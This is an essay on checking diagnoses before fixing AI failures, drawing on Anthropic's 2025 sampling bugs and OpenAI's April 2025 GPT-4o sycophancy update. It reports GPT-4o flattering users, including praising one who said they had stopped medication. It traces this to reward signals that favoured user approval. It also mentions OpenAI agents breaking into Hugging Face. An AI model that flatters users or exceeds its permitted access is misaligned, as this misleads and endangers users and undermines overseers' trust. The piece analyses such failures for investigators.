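# Checking the diagnosis before the fix: second-person verification in AI failure investigations

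## What it means to verify a diagnosis before acting on it

When an AI system misbehaves after release, someone at the company that developed it works out an explanation and changes the system based on it. In second-person verification, a person who did not produce the explanation checks it before anyone changes the system. Researchers in nuclear power, aviation and medicine have studied for decades what happens when people act on a wrong explanation. AI developers have encountered the problem more recently, and most of the public evidence on AI comes from a handful of incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI.

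Suppose a company runs a customer-service chatbot. On Tuesday it shortens the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Wednesday it moves part of the traffic to new servers. On Thursday it changes how much of a long conversation is passed to the model. By Friday users are complaining that the answers have got worse. An engineer sees that the first complaints arrived on Tuesday evening and concludes that the shorter prompt caused the problem.

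The complaints are the symptom, which is what users or monitors observe going wrong before any explanation. The engineer's conclusion is the diagnosis, a claim about what caused the symptom. Putting last week's version back for everybody while the company investigates would be containment, a reversible step that limits harm without depending on the diagnosis. Rewriting the prompt and shipping the new wording would be corrective action, a change that the company chooses because of the diagnosis and means to keep.

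Containment can come first because it works even if the engineer is wrong about the prompt. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, advises engineers in a major outage to limit the damage first, by diverting traffic or switching off subsystems, and to save the logs so they can look for the root cause later. Chan and Cooper (2020), in *Debugging Incidents in Google's Distributed Systems*, examined 20 incidents at the company and found that on-call engineers worked in that order.

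One of their stories shows how a quick remedy can depend on an untested diagnosis. While one engineer was tracing a failure, a second noticed that a supporting service was close to its usage quota, suspected a link, and pushed a configuration change to add quota. He misunderstood the tool, and the change removed a server and error rates rose elsewhere. He thought the change was safe, so he did not watch it closely. His colleague then had two problems mixed together in the logs. Restoring a known earlier version requires far fewer assumptions about the cause than adding quota on a hunch.

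Rolling back to last week's chatbot undoes all three changes at once, though. If the complaints stop, the company learns only that at least one of the changes mattered. The result doesn't support the engineer's theory about the prompt any more than it supports a theory about the servers.

### Four ways an explanation can mislead

The diagnosis may be false. For example, the new servers may be producing the bad answers, and Tuesday's complaints may have been the usual ones that any large service gets. Rewriting the prompt would then change nothing. This is probably the easiest error to recover from, because the complaints continue and somebody investigates again.

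A diagnosis can also be true but incomplete. Perhaps the shorter prompt does harm the answers, but only in long conversations, where Thursday's change has removed the customer's original request from the conversation window. Google warns that several factors may jointly cause a failure that none of them would cause alone. A better prompt will help for a while, but the next change to the window may bring the problem back.

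Masking, in which one fault or workaround hides the effects of another fault, is harder to see. Suppose the old prompt told the model to look up the price list before quoting any price, and this line had been making up for a database that feeds the model outdated prices. Shortening the prompt removed the line, and wrong prices appeared. Restoring the line stops the complaints, which looks like proof of the diagnosis, but the database is still broken. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a real case in which the company's engineers removed an old workaround because they believed they had solved the root cause, and so exposed a deeper fault.

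Finally, several independent causes can produce one symptom. For example, the servers might spoil answers for some customers while the prompt spoils them for others. Anthropic traced two waves of complaints about its Claude models to three causes each. It described the first wave in that 2025 postmortem and the second, from spring 2026, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. An investigator who finds only one of three causes has a correct diagnosis for only some of the users, and can easily dismiss the remaining complaints as late reports of a problem already solved.

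### Stopping too early, or looking only for support

Medical researchers use the term "premature closure" for the failure to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005) examined 100 cases in which doctors had got the diagnosis wrong, 33 of them fatal, and found that premature closure was the most common cause. It was rarely the only cause. The 93 cases in which somebody or something was at fault had an average of 5.9 contributing factors each. Because the study started from known errors, it cannot show how often doctors stop early and turn out to be right.

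An investigator with confirmation bias keeps looking, but spends the time gathering what *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* calls "selective information to reinforce the initial impression". The same paper notes that the bias becomes more likely when information arrives piece by piece, as it does in most incident investigations. A third habit, search satisficing, matters when a failure has several causes. *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning* describes it as blindness to additional diagnoses once the first has been found.

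Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) observed something like premature closure in an experiment reported in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*. They gave 58 medical students 12 written cases to diagnose. Some cases had a misleading detail at the start, some had one at the end, and some had none. In one case, a man with liver cirrhosis had a history of prostate cancer, which could lead students to conclude wrongly that the cancer had returned. On a scale from 0 to 1, students averaged 0.27 without the misleading detail, 0.17 with it at the end, and 0.11 with it at the start, though the difference between the last two scores was not statistically significant. Only the early detail made them read faster, at 0.44 seconds per word compared with 0.49.

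The experiment has two weaknesses. The instructions told the students to work quickly and said that first impressions are often correct, which may have enlarged the effect. Al Essa and colleagues also concede that faster reading would be consistent with confirmation bias.

Researchers disagree about how much missing knowledge contributes to diagnostic error, and this matters for choosing a checker. The 2005 study found inadequate knowledge to be an uncommon cause. Al Essa and colleagues argue that missing knowledge leaves people open to misleading cues, and point to their earlier work, in which the bias disappeared when doctors knew the findings that separate look-alike diseases. If they are right, the person checking the chatbot diagnosis should not only be new to the case but also know how prompt failures and server failures differ.

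### Three kinds of second check

"Getting someone to look at it" can mean three quite different things.

A colleague can reread the engineer's reasoning and ask whether the conclusion follows. This takes minutes and catches slips such as a misread date or a leap from "after the prompt change" to "because of it". It is poor at catching what the engineer left out, since the engineer chose what went into the write-up. Rereading also gives the colleague the first answer before any of the evidence, much as the students met the misleading detail before the rest of the case. (Carrying that result over from medical students to engineers is an inference.)

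A colleague can check a diagnosis by repeating the test behind it. If the engineer compared the old and new prompts on 50 questions, the colleague runs the comparison again. This guards against a fluke or a botched run, but a badly designed test will give the same wrong answer again. Google mentions a firewall that accepts connections from only one address. If that address is the application server's, an engineer who pings the database from a workstation will get no reply and may conclude that the network is down, even though the application server can reach the database. A second engineer who repeats the ping from another workstation will get the same misleading result.

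The most demanding option is for a second investigator to start afresh without seeing the first diagnosis, which duplicates work while users are waiting. Only this is a strictly independent check, because the second investigator reaches a conclusion from the evidence rather than from the first investigator's account. Agreement between the two investigations is strong evidence for the diagnosis, and disagreement produces a rival explanation to test.

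Even then, both people may be prone to the same error. If the new servers send no logs to the company's dashboard, two engineers who start from the dashboard will both overlook them. A second check adds less when the two people tend to make the same errors.

### Evidence a checker can ask for

A checker can ask for four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest: timing, reproduction, ablation, and a prediction that a rival explanation would not make. The ranking is a judgement about how many rival explanations each kind rules out, and an unusually clean reproduction can be stronger evidence than a sloppy ablation.

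Most investigations start with timing, and Google recommends recent changes as a productive first place to look. Timing is useful for ruling out a cause, but it easily misleads investigators trying to identify one. When an internal customer's application slowed down nearly tenfold, Google's engineers could rule out a recent release because the slowdown began on a Saturday, when no changes were under way and the last ones had finished days before. One of Anthropic's 2025 faults entered the system on 5 August, but complaints spiked on 29 August, when a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers exposed many more requests to the fault. The date of the spike therefore pointed to the routine change, even though the fault was already there.

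Reproducing a failure means making it happen again under known conditions, so that an engineer can study it. Google treats the ability to reproduce a problem at will as definitive proof of its cause, but admits that live systems often do not allow it. Even when engineers can reproduce a fault, it may not be the one that users encountered. The engineer may well find a question that the shorter prompt handles badly, which would show that the prompt has a flaw but not that the flaw explains Friday's complaints.

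Ablation goes further by removing one suspected cause at a time to see whether the failure changes. For the chatbot, the company would restore the old prompt but keep the new servers and the new conversation window. Anthropic ablated individual lines of a system prompt in 2026. If the new prompt and the new servers are each enough to spoil an answer, removing only one changes nothing, and the company could wrongly rule out both.

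The strongest evidence comes from a test for which the rival explanations predict different results. For example, short conversations that use the new prompt on the old servers should still go wrong if the prompt is at fault, but not if the new servers are. Predicting that complaints will fall after a full rollback is useless for choosing between the explanations, because all of them imply it. Google similarly describes the ideal test as one with mutually exclusive alternatives, so that the result rules one group of hypotheses in and another out.

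### Why AI systems are hard to diagnose

Verifying a diagnosis is harder in AI systems than in ordinary software, partly because their outputs vary by chance. A language model usually picks each next word at random from a weighted list, so a single answer proves little, especially if it is good. Anthropic's fault of 5 August at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. At that rate, if requests are independent, a checker who sends 100 of them has a 45% chance of missing the fault, and needs to send about 375 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, recommends fixing the random seed (the number that determines the "random" choices) when re-creating a failure. That helps with chance in the model but does little about chance in the systems around it. Another of Anthropic's 2025 faults came and went depending on which operations ran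 before or after it, and even on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

Many changes also ship together. The three changes behind the 2026 complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, reached different users on different schedules, and Anthropic says their combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent decline. The problem is an old one. Chan and Cooper also describe responders who struggled to isolate a fault because changes had been made throughout the system at the same time.

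Diagnoses can also be hard to verify because the effects of training spread. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains why the company's models had started to mention goblins and gremlins so often. The habit was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as everywhere else. A hurried investigator could have blamed the personality and stopped there. OpenAI retired it in March 2026 and the mentions dropped, as that diagnosis would predict. But the next model, GPT-5.5, launched without the personality, and its rate of goblin mentions went up again.

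The deeper cause was a reward signal (part of the scoring that steers a model during training) that favoured creature metaphors. Training then spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. OpenAI worked around the problem in Codex, its coding tool, by adding an instruction to avoid goblins. A checker who later counted mentions of goblins in Codex's output would be measuring the effect of that instruction along with the effect of any repair to the training.

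When investigating AI agents, which are models that take actions through software tools, the main evidence is often the transcript of the agent's reasoning, messages and actions during a run. The model's own explanation of what went wrong is another output of the system under investigation, and the model may lack the facts to explain the failure correctly. For example, one of the 2026 faults in Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, leaving it with less and less record of why it had made its choices. If a user had asked it to explain an old edit, it would presumably have reconstructed its reasons, however fluent the answer. A model's account of itself can suggest a hypothesis, but that hypothesis needs the same tests as any other.

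### What developers publish about their practice

Two brief searches on 4 December 2026 found no published rule at an AI developer that requires a second person to approve a diagnosis rather than a code change. The searches did not cover the developers' safety frameworks, and a company may have such a rule without publishing it. The result is therefore weak evidence that no developer has published such a rule, and weaker evidence that none follows one.

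The closest published practice comes from Google's handbook on running large computing services, which is not specific to AI models. The practice is a review of the postmortem, a written account of an incident, its causes and the planned changes. In Google's *Postmortem Culture*, teams ask a group of senior engineers to assess the first draft, and one suggested question is whether the root cause was "sufficiently deep". Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017), in *Postmortem Action Items*, describe review meetings that go through the timeline and the root cause, and they warn against plans that patch symptoms. Such a review could stop a misguided long-term repair. But Google does not present the review as something a fix must wait for, and asking whether a cause is deep enough is different from asking whether it is the right cause.

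Anthropic's published reforms mostly concern changes and tests. After the 2025 faults, it promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous checks on live systems and better debugging tools. After the 2026 faults, it promised broader testing of every change to Claude Code's system prompt, tools that make prompt changes easier to review, and gradual rollouts. These reforms may well catch more faults before release, and the better tests would help anyone checking a diagnosis. None of them assigns a second person to check the diagnosis, and a reviewer can approve code that has no errors but fixes the wrong problem.

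After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said it had worked with external advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of the incident. This was a form of second-person verification, but it covered one incident, and OpenAI stated no commitment to repeat it. In November OpenAI named four outside assessors for its models and safety features. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from one of them, Apollo Research, and choose which staff Apollo's researchers speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that current reporting regimes do not reliably ensure independent investigation of AI incidents either.

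## Anthropic's dropped-token bug: a fix that removed a working safeguard

In August 2025 Anthropic's engineers deleted a workaround from the software that chooses Claude's words. They had repaired the fault it compensated for, so it looked redundant. But the workaround had also hidden a second fault, and without it some of Claude's answers got worse. Nearly all the public evidence comes from the postmortem Anthropic published that September, which is detailed but is the company's account of its own mistake.

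### How a language model picks its next token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model gives a score to every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its best-scoring tokens. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through an example in which a customer-support agent has four candidate tokens:

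| Candidate token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order about 64% of the time. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so most software treats it as a special case and always picks the most probable token.

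Before drawing a token, the software usually discards unlikely ones. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.95 and a temperature of 1, the agent above would keep the first three candidates, which add up to 0.981, and could no longer deny the request. Anthropic typically sets p at 0.99 or 0.999, which removes only very unlikely tokens.

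To apply top-p, the software has to identify the most probable tokens. This takes a lot of computing resources for Claude, because Anthropic splits each model across tens of chips or more and has to combine numbers from all of them. On TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, Anthropic therefore used a shortcut called approximate top-k.

Chern, Hechtman and colleagues (2022), in *TPU-KNN*, describe how the shortcut works. It divides the list into bins, keeps only the best item in each bin, and sorts the survivors. An item from the true top k drops out only if it shares a bin with a better one. If the top k items fall into L bins at random, Chern and colleagues estimate that the expected share of them that survives is:

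((L − 1)/L)^(k − 1)

By this formula, keeping an expected 95% of the top 50 tokens takes about 960 bins. JAX, the programming library that provides the operation, also has a default target of 95%. For k = 1, the formula gives exactly 1, because the most probable token overall is also the most probable token in its bin. So the shortcut may lose a lower-ranked token, but by design it should never lose the first.

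### A missing token and a plausible cause

In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. The error is easy to recognise at that setting because the most probable token is the only correct choice. At a higher temperature, the token's absence would look like a normal result of random sampling. The engineers deployed a workaround for the temperature-zero case.

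About eight months later, they had an explanation involving arithmetic precision. Claude's next-token probabilities are in bf16, which uses 16 bits per number, but the part of the TPU that processes them works natively in fp32, which uses 32. XLA, the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, can make a program run faster by converting some operations to 32 bits. It does this only if the `xla_allow_excess_precision` setting is on, which is the default in Google's source code. Two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could therefore use differently rounded versions of the same number.

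A toy example shows how this can make a token disappear. The numbers are invented, and the comparison is an illustration rather than Anthropic's code. The bf16 format keeps only seven binary digits after the leading 1. A tutorial for PyTorch, another machine-learning library, gives an example of a number that loses its eighth digit in bf16. Between 0.25 and 0.5, neighbouring bf16 values are 2^−9, or about 0.00195, apart.

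Suppose token A has a probability of 0.4012 and token B has 0.4008. The nearest bf16 value to both is 0.400390625. If every operation uses the rounded numbers, A and B tie and the software picks one of them, which is almost harmless.

Now suppose one operation finds the maximum probability in 32 bits and gets 0.4012. The next operation keeps only tokens whose stored probability is at least that maximum. Token A's stored probability is 0.4004, rounded down from 0.4012, so the software discards the most probable token. It also discards token B and chooses a much less likely token.

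If A's probability had been 0.4002, with B's slightly lower, A would have rounded up to 0.4004 and been kept. Tiny changes in the probabilities can make this kind of fault appear or disappear, which fits Anthropic's report that tokens were dropped only occasionally.

The engineers supported their theory with a minimised reproducer, a short program that triggers the mismatch on demand, which they merged as part of a change on 11 August 2025. Anthropic has since acknowledged that the compiler's setting is supposed to allow this behaviour, so the December "bug" was not a compiler bug. This barely affects the diagnosis, because a permitted mismatch can still remove a token.

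### What the workaround had been hiding

In late August Anthropic deployed a rewrite of its sampling code that fixed the precision problem, improved the handling of tokens close to the top-p threshold, and removed the December workaround. The postmortem dates this change to 25 August in its summary of the bug and to 26 August in its longer explanation. The later date looks more likely, because the postmortem's timeline has one faulty deployment on each day and a different bug accounts for the first. Anthropic's status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), also dates the start of the problem to 26 August.

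With the workaround gone, approximate top-k sometimes returned completely wrong results. It could drop the most probable token, the one error its design should rule out. Anthropic attributes this to a latent compiler bug. The failure appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together). The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

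Someone outside Anthropic would have found this bug very hard to diagnose. The most revealing test, running the model at temperature zero, has since become harder. According to the tutorial site Real Python, Anthropic's developer API rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic first observed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on 4 September. It later noticed user reports of problems with Claude Opus 3 that were compatible with the same bug, and rolled back the change there too on 12 September. The engineers could not reproduce the fault on Claude Sonnet 4, even after what Anthropic calls extensive investigation. They rolled back the change on that model anyway as a precaution, which is a clear case of containment.

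Anthropic's public explanation changed during those days. On 9 September it listed the issue as resolved and said it had affected some requests to Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later it added Opus 3. In the postmortem, Anthropic moved Sonnet 4 from the confirmed list to models it believed the bug "could have impacted". So the company had announced a resolution while Opus 3 was still running the faulty code, and had been more certain about Sonnet 4 than its evidence later justified. It did say on 9 September that it was still monitoring for problems, which presumably helped it find the rest.

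The engineers also wrote a second reproducer, for the approximate top-k fault, and sent it to the compiler engineers who had developed the algorithm. The code failed on TPUs but returned correct results on ordinary processors (CPUs). An error in the program's logic should have produced wrong results on both, so this was stronger evidence than the TPU failure alone that the problem lay in how the operation ran on TPUs.

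Anthropic came closest to second-person verification when it sent the reproducer to the compiler's engineers. They could run the code themselves and knew the algorithm better than anyone at Anthropic, but they received the reproducer only after the fault had reached users. Anthropic does not publish their reply, but it says the two teams were working on a fix, which suggests that the engineers accepted the diagnosis.

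Meanwhile Anthropic switched from approximate to exact top-k and standardised some other operations on 32-bit arithmetic. It had used the approximate version because it was faster, though even that is slow at ranking large lists on TPUs. In one example in *Faster Approximate Top-K* (2025), selecting the largest 2% of a model's internal values with the same JAX operation took nine times as long as the matrix multiplication before it. But Anthropic found while investigating that exact top-k was no longer prohibitively slow, and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

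This repair depended much less on a complete diagnosis than the August rewrite did. If tokens go missing in approximate top-k, replacing it works even if no one understands what the compiler was doing wrong.

### Two other faults in the same weeks

While the dropped-token bug was affecting users, two unrelated faults were also making Claude's answers worse.

The older bug was a routing error. From 5 August, some short requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for inputs of up to a million tokens. The misrouted share was 0.8% at first, rose sharply after the change in load balancing on 29 August, and reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. Because the routing was "sticky", follow-up messages would probably go to the same wrong server, so some users had a consistently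 bad experience while others noticed nothing.

The other fault corrupted the output directly. On 25 August Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to its TPU servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and some code had obvious syntax errors.

| Fault | Models affected | Started | Anthropic's response |
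|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Routing fix from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | Rollback on 2 September |
| Dropped tokens | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3; possibly Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September; Sonnet 4 undated |

The faults were hardest to diagnose in Sonnet 4, which had at least two of them, and possibly all three, in the last days of August. A wrong word in an answer could come from a good token being dropped or a bad token becoming more probable, and the user would see much the same thing either way.

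Anthropic deployed the routing fix and rolled back Haiku 3.5 on the same day, 4 September, so a drop in overall complaints afterwards could support either diagnosis. The routing fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September, so some complaints would have continued in the meantime even though the diagnosis was correct.

Comparing platforms would have narrowed the search less than one might expect, because Amazon's customers would have had fewer complaints under any of the three diagnoses. The corrupted output and the dropped tokens affected only Anthropic's own service, and the routing error was far rarer elsewhere, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform.

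Comparing models would have worked better. According to Anthropic, Haiku 3.5 had only the dropped-token fault, and engineers first observed the fault in that model. It is a reasonable guess that the fault was easier to spot there because the other two were absent.

Anthropic says its evaluations did not capture the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Its privacy controls also restrict when engineers can read users' conversations, which kept them from examining many of the bad answers. Willison (2025), an independent software developer, singled out these controls and the number of hardware platforms as notable complications. A second investigator at Anthropic would presumably have worked under the same controls and with the same evaluations, and might well have missed the same problems as the first.

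### What a second person could have asked

Anthropic does not say who, if anyone, reviewed the diagnosis of 11 August. The engineers merged a reproducer into the company's code, and software teams commonly have a colleague approve such changes, so someone may well have looked at it. The record does not show whether a second person checked the explanation and missed the gap or nobody checked it.

I̶t̶ is easy to imagine the diagnosis passing a normal review.

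## GPT-4o's sycophancy: rollback first, explanation later

In April 2025, four months before Anthropic deleted its workaround, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them when it should have objected. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later published two posts that gave different accounts of the cause.

The update changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a comic example, in which a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Other replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the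 walls. ChatGPT told the user it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

### Limiting the harm

Most of the dates come from the second of the company's two posts, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Rolled out the update | Launch |
| Late on 27 April | Changed the system prompt | Mostly containment |
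| 28–29 April | Restored the previous version | Containment |
| 29 April | Published its first explanation and a list of remedies | Diagnosis and planned corrective action |
| 2 May | Published a fuller explanation and changes to its launch process | Revised diagnosis and further plans |

The rollback took about 24 hours. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) notes that free users got the old version back before paying subscribers did. The rollback relied on a single assumption, that the previous version was better.

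The rollback removed the April increase in sycophancy but left whatever sycophancy had been there in March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times, report that the company went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, in a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*.

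The system-prompt change is harder to classify as a stopgap or a repair. It was quick and reversible, and OpenAI says it was meant to reduce the harm while the company prepared the rollback. But Georgetown Law cites Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If he was right, OpenAI was repairing one of the causes on Sunday night. OpenAI did not list the system message as a cause in either of its published explanations.

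The prompt change also made the evidence harder to interpret, because any improvement on Monday could have come from the new prompt or from the rollback. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it adjusted the prompt "for the model that remained in production". This suggests that the restored model was not running exactly as it had in March.

### How a thumbs-up can turn into flattery

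OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the training software scores them, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. Each score combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight OpenAI gives each one shapes the finished model.

Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan. The main reward signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6. A second signal, based on users' thumbs-up ratings, gives the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its own.) If the thumbs-up signal counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. The flattering answer wins once the thumbs-up signal counts for more than a third of the total. At 40%,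 for example, it wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

Now suppose the company adds two new signals that favor flattery equally and count for 20% each. Either one would be harmless alone, but together they make the flattering answer win. An engineer who retrained the model without the thumbs-up signal would see the flattery disappear and might conclude that the thumbs-up data was the whole cause, even though removing the other signal would have worked equally well.

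### From one cause to several

OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave essentially one cause: the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This explanation probably came from a meeting that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe. On Monday 28 April, teams met in an improvised war room, examined what had gone into the update, and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI published the post the next day.

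Three days later, OpenAI gave a more complicated explanation. The update had combined changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the shift.

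OpenAI hedged nearly all of this. It called the account an "early assessment" and said each change "may have played a part". It had seen cases where memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The Decoder left out this caveat and reported that memory had made sycophancy stronger.

Willison, the developer who had also commented on Anthropic's 2025 faults, called the first post "relatively thin" in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. He was delighted with the second, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025) compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage. Georgetown Law's July brief, however, objected that OpenAI had released only high-level summaries of its fixes, with no technical details, and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

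The second account is more informative, but it doesn't explain GG. If OpenAI introduced the thumbs-up signal in April, it cannot have caused the flattery in March. In the first post, OpenAI describes thumbs-up feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, but in the second it says the April update "introduced" this feedback as an additional reward signal. OpenAI may have used the data in some other way before. If it didn't, the diagnosis explains at most why sycophancy got worse, and something else had already made the model sycophantic.

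Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, has a rival explanation. According to The Decoder, he says developers deliberately trained ChatGPT to flatter people because users are extremely sensitive to honest descriptions of their personalities. This is one person's account, and it does not explain the jump in sycophancy in April, but it could help explain why earlier versions also flattered people.

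OpenAI announced fixes in its first post, before it publicly described a combined effect. It said it would revise how it collected and weighted feedback, refine its training and system prompts, and let users choose from several default personalities. The personality options later included "Nerdy", which led to the goblins.

### The testers who noticed

Before the launch, several people at OpenAI tried the update and disliked it. They gave a second opinion on whether the model was ready, but they were not verifying a diagnosis, since nothing had yet failed in public.

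The update was one of a handful of candidates that had scored well on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then compared them in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of a candidate called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it did too much to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language.

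The two accounts of this warning differ. OpenAI says some expert testers found the behaviour slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI has an interest in making the warning sound vague, and employees who recall it months later may remember it as clearer than it was. In both accounts, testers objected and the company launched anyway because the user data looked good. OpenAI has since called this the wrong decision, and Willison considers it the biggest mistake of the episode.

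The A/B tests were a poor check on this model. OpenAI had trained it partly on thumbs-up data, and the tests counted thumbs-ups, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that had learned to win immediate approval would do well in both training and the tests. The expert testers were useful because they judged the answers by a different standard.

OpenAI also had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, although sycophancy went against its own guidelines for its models and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, asks what the tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. Even a bad score might not have stopped the launch, since OpenAI says it had used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases. It has since promised to treat such problems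 as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good.

### Has anyone tested the explanation?

The direct test would be to retrain the April update without the suspected changes and measure sycophancy after each run. Neither of OpenAI's two posts reports such a test, nor does the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI may have run one privately, but outsiders could not because they lack the model and its training data.

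Trying every combination of the three named changes would take eight versions of the model, and OpenAI's list of changes was incomplete. OpenAI says that it often tests small adjustments separately before combining them, so it may already have had versions of GPT-4o with only one change each. If so, scoring those for sycophancy would have taken less work and helped to choose between the two explanations. The first explanation would have been favored if the version with only the thumbs-up signal was already sycophantic, and the second if none of the single-change versions was.

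OpenAI could also have audited the reward signal. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a theoretical paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, shows that further training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the model's high-scoring answers. A company can check for this by comparing the scores of flattering and honest answers to the same questions. When OpenAI investigated the goblins, it made a similar comparison between answers to the same problems with and without the creature words, and found that the suspect signal scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of datasets. OpenAI has published no comparable figure for the thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o.

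*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, describes the closest public experiment. The researchers built a reward signal that predicted whether users would react to an answer with a heart emoji, then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to this signal (0, 0.1 or 0.3). In live tests, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts than the 0 version, and the 0.3 version received 28% more. The 0.3 version also became more positive and "bubbly" in tone, while its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When the researchers optimized too hard for the signal, the model began closing conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

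This is good evidence that a signal based on users' reactions can change a model's personality by itself, and that A/B tests may favor the change. But the evidence is about hearts and Llama, not thumbs-ups and GPT-4o, and a bubbly tone is different from agreeing with someone who is wrong.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, gives some reason to doubt that people generally reward flattery. The researchers examined three datasets in which people had chosen between answers, and measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. However, in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers, the gap rose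 to 23.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena's votes are probably the most similar to ChatGPT's thumbs-ups, so the study weakens the general theory that people reward flattery more than it weakens OpenAI's diagnosis. The researchers did not train models on the choices.

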